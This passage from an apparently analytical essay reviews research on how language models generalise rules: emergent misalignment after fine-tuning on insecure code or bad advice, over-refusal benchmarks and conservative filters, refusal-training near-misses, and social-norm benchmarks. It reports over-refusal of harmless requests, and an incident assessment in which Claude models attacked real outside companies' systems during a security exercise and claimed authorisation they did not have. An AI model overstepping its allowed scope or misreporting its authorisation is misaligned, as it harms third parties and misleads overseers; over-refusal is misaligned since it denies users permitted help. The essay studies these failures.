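Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four topics and measured how much training raised the log-probability of prewritten bad answers to unrelated questions. Training on all four topics together raised it by 128 units. Merging four models, each trained on one topic, raised it by 116, and training on good data spread over four topics raised it by 115.

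Training on bad data from several topics together had a larger effect than the separate trainings combined, though the gain was only about a tenth of the total. The gain also depended on the measure. When Nadaf subtracted the change in the probability of good answers, the merged model scored higher than the bad mixture, although the bad mixture still scored higher than the good one.

The models' actual answers were inconclusive. Models trained on four topics gave bad answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on a single topic, but the difference was not statistically significant. Models trained on only code and finance gave bad answers 41.0% of the time, more than those trained on all four topics.

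This is weak support for the prediction. Even if the effect is real, the model may not have inferred a wider category. When the training data covers more topics, more of the test questions will resemble it, and Li and colleagues found that misbehaviour depends on that resemblance. Variety also has less room to broaden generalisation here than in the word-learning experiments. People who had seen three Dalmatians mostly applied the word only to other Dalmatians, whereas bad advice on a single topic already affects a model's answers on many others.

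### Copying a violation that nobody has labelled

In the island experiment, people saw each ribbon-wearer labeled as a rule-breaker. Fine-tuning on insecure code instead trains the model to give the flawed code as its answer, so code that a programmer would call a violation serves as an example of compliance.

A closer human comparison is an apprentice whose master gives customers less than they paid for. Nobody tells him that this is wrong. He might conclude that this shop cheats its customers, that everyone in the trade does, or that he works for a crook and should become one too. He has to infer what conduct people expect of him and how far that expectation extends, rather than the scope of a prohibition.

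These experiments therefore don't test the first prediction, that labelled violations yield narrow prohibitions. The educational data comes closest, since the user labels the code as vulnerable when requesting it, but the user also gives a reason for wanting it. Training a model on requests for vulnerable code that give no reason would show whether the label alone is enough.

The size principle behind that prediction gets little support either. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on bad career advice and found that a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, caused slightly more misbehaviour elsewhere than all 5,900. The direction fits the principle, since more examples from one topic should favour a narrower reading, but thousands of extra examples should have overwhelmed the broad reading. Training scored only the model's answers, so a lesson confined to careers would have had no advantage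 over a broader one.

The second prediction, that compliant examples yield broad prohibitions, explains very little here. A model shown only flawed code might learn that it mustn't write secure code, but that would not lead it to praise Nazis.

The fourth prediction, that earlier rules shift expectations about new ones, fits the evidence better if we extend it from rules to characters. Pretraining text describes many people and fictional villains who have several faults at once. A learner who had absorbed this pattern would expect someone who secretly sabotages code to be untrustworthy in other ways, much as Ayars and Nichols's participants expected a new rule to resemble the earlier ones. Nadaf found that a shared component was already present before any training on bad conduct, which fits this account. However, the model had already been through chat training, so the component need not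 have come from pretraining.

The fifth prediction, about stated reasons, has the most direct support, because training GPT-4o on the same flawed code had very different effects depending on why the user wanted it. But the Hitler experiment shows that a model can learn a statement's wording as a trigger without treating it as a reason. A developer who gives an acceptable reason for bad examples in training therefore needs to test the model on prompts that contain that reason, similar wording, and even the opposite reason.

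## Rules applied too widely and too narrowly in released models

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the examples and compared models whose training differed in a known way. Outsiders can't do this with models that companies release, but they can observe how those models apply rules. Released models refuse some harmless requests and break some rules their developers meant them to follow, and the same model may do both.

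### Harmless questions with dangerous words

A programmer might ask a chatbot "How to kill a python process", meaning how to stop a running program written in Python. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that the question contains the word "kill" and even the phrase "how to kill a python", but its intent is harmless. A model that refuses to answer has applied a rule about violence too widely, to a question about software, which researchers call over-refusal.

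The first benchmarks for over-refusal included XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025). They use harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because ordinary questions hardly reveal the problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports tests of two defences against misuse. With either defence, the refusal rate on ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions averaged below 1%. On XSTest, however, the rate rose from 12% without a defence to 21% with one and 28% with the other.

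Recent over-refusal rates vary widely. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept spoken requests. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless requests that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Many models also did poorly on the benchmark's combined score, which covers both over-refusal and failure to refuse harmful requests. Some models refused more when instructed to scrutinise requests than when instructed to be helpful, but instructions to scrutinise had little effect on others and even reduced some refusals.

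Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers both errors. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found a similar pattern in the previous release, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had very low over-refusal but gave some worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm.

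OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its safeguards and obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that refused every question about computer security would score 100% on this test, so we can infer little about scope from these figures unless we also know how often each model refuses harmless security questions.

Comparing error rates from different benchmarks is risky. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of openly available models, warns that how often models apply rules too widely or too narrowly depends heavily on the benchmark, the prompts, the setting and who or what judges the answers.

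### Refusals that come from a filter

Users of Claude Fable 5 could get far more refusals than the model's own over-refusal rate suggests, because Anthropic also screened queries with separate filters. When a filter flagged a query, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

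Outside testers saw much higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and evaluators for the Agents' Last Exam benchmark reported them on about 35% of tasks. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's average, since most sessions probably don't involve biology or cybersecurity, but they make that average a poor guide to what a biologist would experience.

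The filters' refusals are also weak evidence of how the model itself generalizes. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, including in the November release described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In its card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic says it accepted blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". A filter that blocks a harmless biology question goes beyond the rule's purpose, but its developers knowingly allowed this.

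### What refusal examples teach

Some over-refusal comes from training. Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) that the model then also associates refusal with the harmless parts of those requests. One of their examples is a request for instructions on breaking into an office filing cabinet and stealing documents. Refusing it fits a rule against helping with theft, but also a rule against discussing filing cabinets or a rule against explaining the steps of anything.

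Researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful request and keep the rest. For example, a request involving a filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents legally and securely. Before training, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything turned down 4% of these near-misses. After training on refusals alone, it turned down all of them. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers, it still turned down 71% of them. It refused less often when the researchers reworded the near-misses to resemble the original requests less.

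The researchers then used 248 near-misses as training examples, each with a helpful answer, and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples.

| Training of Llama 3 | Ordinary chat requests refused | Maths problems refused | Hard OR-Bench requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| Refusals and about 22,000 ordinary examples | 57% | 96% | almost 100% | 1% |
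| Refusals and 248 near-misses | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The near-misses worked much better than the far larger set of ordinary examples, but they also led the model to answer more harmful requests. Their closeness to the harmful requests mattered, since with looser paraphrases the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary chat requests, about as many as with the ordinary examples.

We would expect this over-refusal if fine-tuning doesn't favour narrow rules, because refusing everything fits the refusal examples as well as refusing only harmful requests does. A near-miss, which is a permitted case just outside the intended boundary, rules out the wider rule. An ordinary permitted example may not, because a model can learn to recognise the general look of such examples and refuse everything else. That might explain why the model refused maths problems.

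The effect is probably smaller in commercial models, because their developers would notice if a chatbot refused to do arithmetic. Xue and colleagues used small models and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently. For Llama 3, their figures show a higher refusal rate on every test of harmless requests than before training, although they write that near-misses brought over-refusal below its original level.

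*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety answers into a statement of refusal and a rationale, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, likely because a stock phrase is the same for every harmful request, whereas a rationale has to mention what was wrong with the particular request.

### Norms that nobody mentions

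Over-refusal benchmarks test for rules that models apply too widely, while *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for norms that models fail to apply. It contains 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In every scene, an agent can reach its goal with or without breaking a social norm that its instructions don't mention. For example, the agent has to get to a bin across the road, and a crosswalk is in view.

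GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned the agent's actions in every scene under three conditions: with only the goal, with the goal and a general reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the goal and the specific rule. The table shows how often they complied with the norm. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Guidance | All three models | Gemini 3 Pro | Average of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
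|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 24.7% | 21.6% | about 26% |
| General reminder | 43.9% | 43.5% | about 44% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 70.4% | just over 60% |

When given only the goal, the models reached it 67.4% of the time, so they mostly failed to follow the norm rather than failing at the task. The general reminder "Please follow traffic rules" doesn't mention crosswalks, so a model that complies only after seeing it must already have known the norm but not applied it.

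The failures that remain when models are given the specific rule show how much of the problem lies in carrying out the norm. Compliance with the norm of staying out of other people's bedrooms rose from 1% when models were given only the goal to 71% when they were given the rule. For crossing the road, compliance hardly changed, from 37% to 39%, so models usually didn't use the crosswalk even when they had just read that they should.

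Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a large database, but compliance was 24.5%, close to the rate with no help. A description of the relevant facts, such as the position of the crosswalk, raised it to 67.1%. They conclude that models have more trouble identifying what matters in a scene than knowing general norms.

This is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards the descriptions. The researchers didn't check whether the retrieved norms were relevant. Some descriptions also included instructions to the agent, such as to consider whether it should enter the bedroom. Even a neutral remark about a crosswalk suggests that the crosswalk matters, much as the father showed his son that taking off a hat mattered by saying "Look".

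The benchmark's concept of a norm is also open to dispute. In one task, a hungry agent's goal is to eat some bread, and it complies with the norm only if it washes the bowl afterwards. No model washed the bowl without guidance. The models may have learned that people should wash up after a meal, but treated the task as finished once the agent had eaten.

One result suggests that a stated rule can also make models too cautious. In the task, a lost agent needs to ask someone for directions without interrupting people who are talking. Stating the rule raised compliance from 69% to 93%, but the share of runs in which the agent both complied and asked for directions fell from 56% to 43%. In half of the runs with the rule, the agent complied without asking anyone. It may have interpreted "don't interrupt a conversation" as "don't approach people", although it could have failed to ask for other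 reasons.

### How far a permission reached

Permissions also have a scope, and a model that interprets one too widely will break the prohibitions around it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents of this kind. In each, a Claude model had to find a secret on a fictional organisation's machine as part of a security exercise. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models then acted on real systems belonging to outsiders.

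The instructions didn't say which systems the exercise covered. In the barn experiments, adults who heard only what was allowed concluded that everything else was forbidden. These models, by contrast, had permission to attack one target and extended that permission to others. But the adults knew their list of rules was complete and had nothing to gain from the green barn, whereas the models were trying to finish a task.

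Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its website was reachable and its name nearly matched the fictional target's. Anthropic replayed the incident from certain points with small changes and measured how often the model kept accessing the company's system, even if only to read from it.

| What Anthropic added | How often Claude Opus 4.7 continued |
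|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note in its instructions that access was prohibited | 0% |

The model's conduct therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, not on whether the company was real. It also assumed permission too easily. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when then asked who had granted it, it always admitted it had none.

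During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the outside systems were simulated. Anthropic showed the evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Adding more signs that the systems were real made the model mention that possibility more often but hardly changed what it did. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that it had reached the public internet.

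Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope came immediately before its next action. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%. The model could evidently apply the limit, but the limit had much less effect as the model continued with the task.

Having no way to stop may have made things worse. A third model lost access to its assigned target and looked for others. When Anthropic replayed this with an option to end a broken exercise without penalty, the model used the option every time, within four turns of losing the target. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had repeatedly tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so didn't work.

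Newer models do better in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was fake. OpenAI ran a similar test with a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

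### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the cause

To learn why a released model applies a rule too widely or too narrowly, we would need to know what examples it was trained on, and companies keep most of these secret. Anthropic describes the training data for its 5.1 models as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-generated material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers types and quantities of data. These descriptions don't show whether a model that refuses harmless chemistry questions was trained on any near-misses (harmless chemistry questions that resemble dangerous ones).

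Even full access to the training data may not show why a model applies a rule too widely or too narrowly, because several causes act at once. Anthropic examined its training records and found no single cause for the biased reasoning in the incidents. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, which may make models more likely to assume they are in one. In some of those tasks, the intended solution was unavailable, and models tried improper ones.

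Anthropic had also left a few exercises out of Mythos 5's training because it worried that they made the model lazy. These exercises made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Laziness would have been overgeneralization, since the model would have learned to give up on tasks it could properly finish. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. A version of the model trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4 for the released version. This is fairly direct evidence that the omission was one cause of the released model's biased reasoning, and only Anthropic could have obtained it.

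People may also disagree about what scope the developer intended, or the scope may vary. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so a refusal that is correct for one user may be an error for another. The security exercises had no stated boundary, although they clearly weren't meant to include companies that had never agreed to take part.

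In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it considered the models' reasoning biased and their behaviour reckless. It also arranged for the evaluation group METR to investigate independently.

### How one model can make both errors

A model can be too strict and too lenient at the same time if it relies on the wrong feature of a request. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful requests contain alarming words, and so do 10 of 100 harmless ones. A model that refuses only the requests that contain these words will refuse 10 harmless requests and answer 20 harmful ones.

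If a model refuses requests that contain alarming words, and its developers make it refuse mildly alarming words too, it will answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the model has to judge requests by something better than their wording, such as what someone could do with the answer. The near-miss examples in the study by Xue and colleagues seem to have helped mainly by getting the model to do this. Compared with ordinary examples, they reduced refusals of maths problems far more than they increased answers to harmful requests.

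A rule's scope has several dimensions, and a model can make it too wide in one and too narrow in another. For example, it may apply a rule to too many topics but in too few settings. A chatbot might refuse to discuss killing a Python process but take a harmful action when it has tools, as some models trained mainly on chats did. Similarly, a model that leans towards inaction in moral dilemmas may persist recklessly when it has a task to finish.

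Developers therefore need to test cases on both sides of each boundary. For a rule about when to abandon a task, they could pair a task that has no permitted solution with another that looks equally hopeless but can be solved within the rules. A model that always gives up would pass only the first test, and a model that never gives up would pass only the second.
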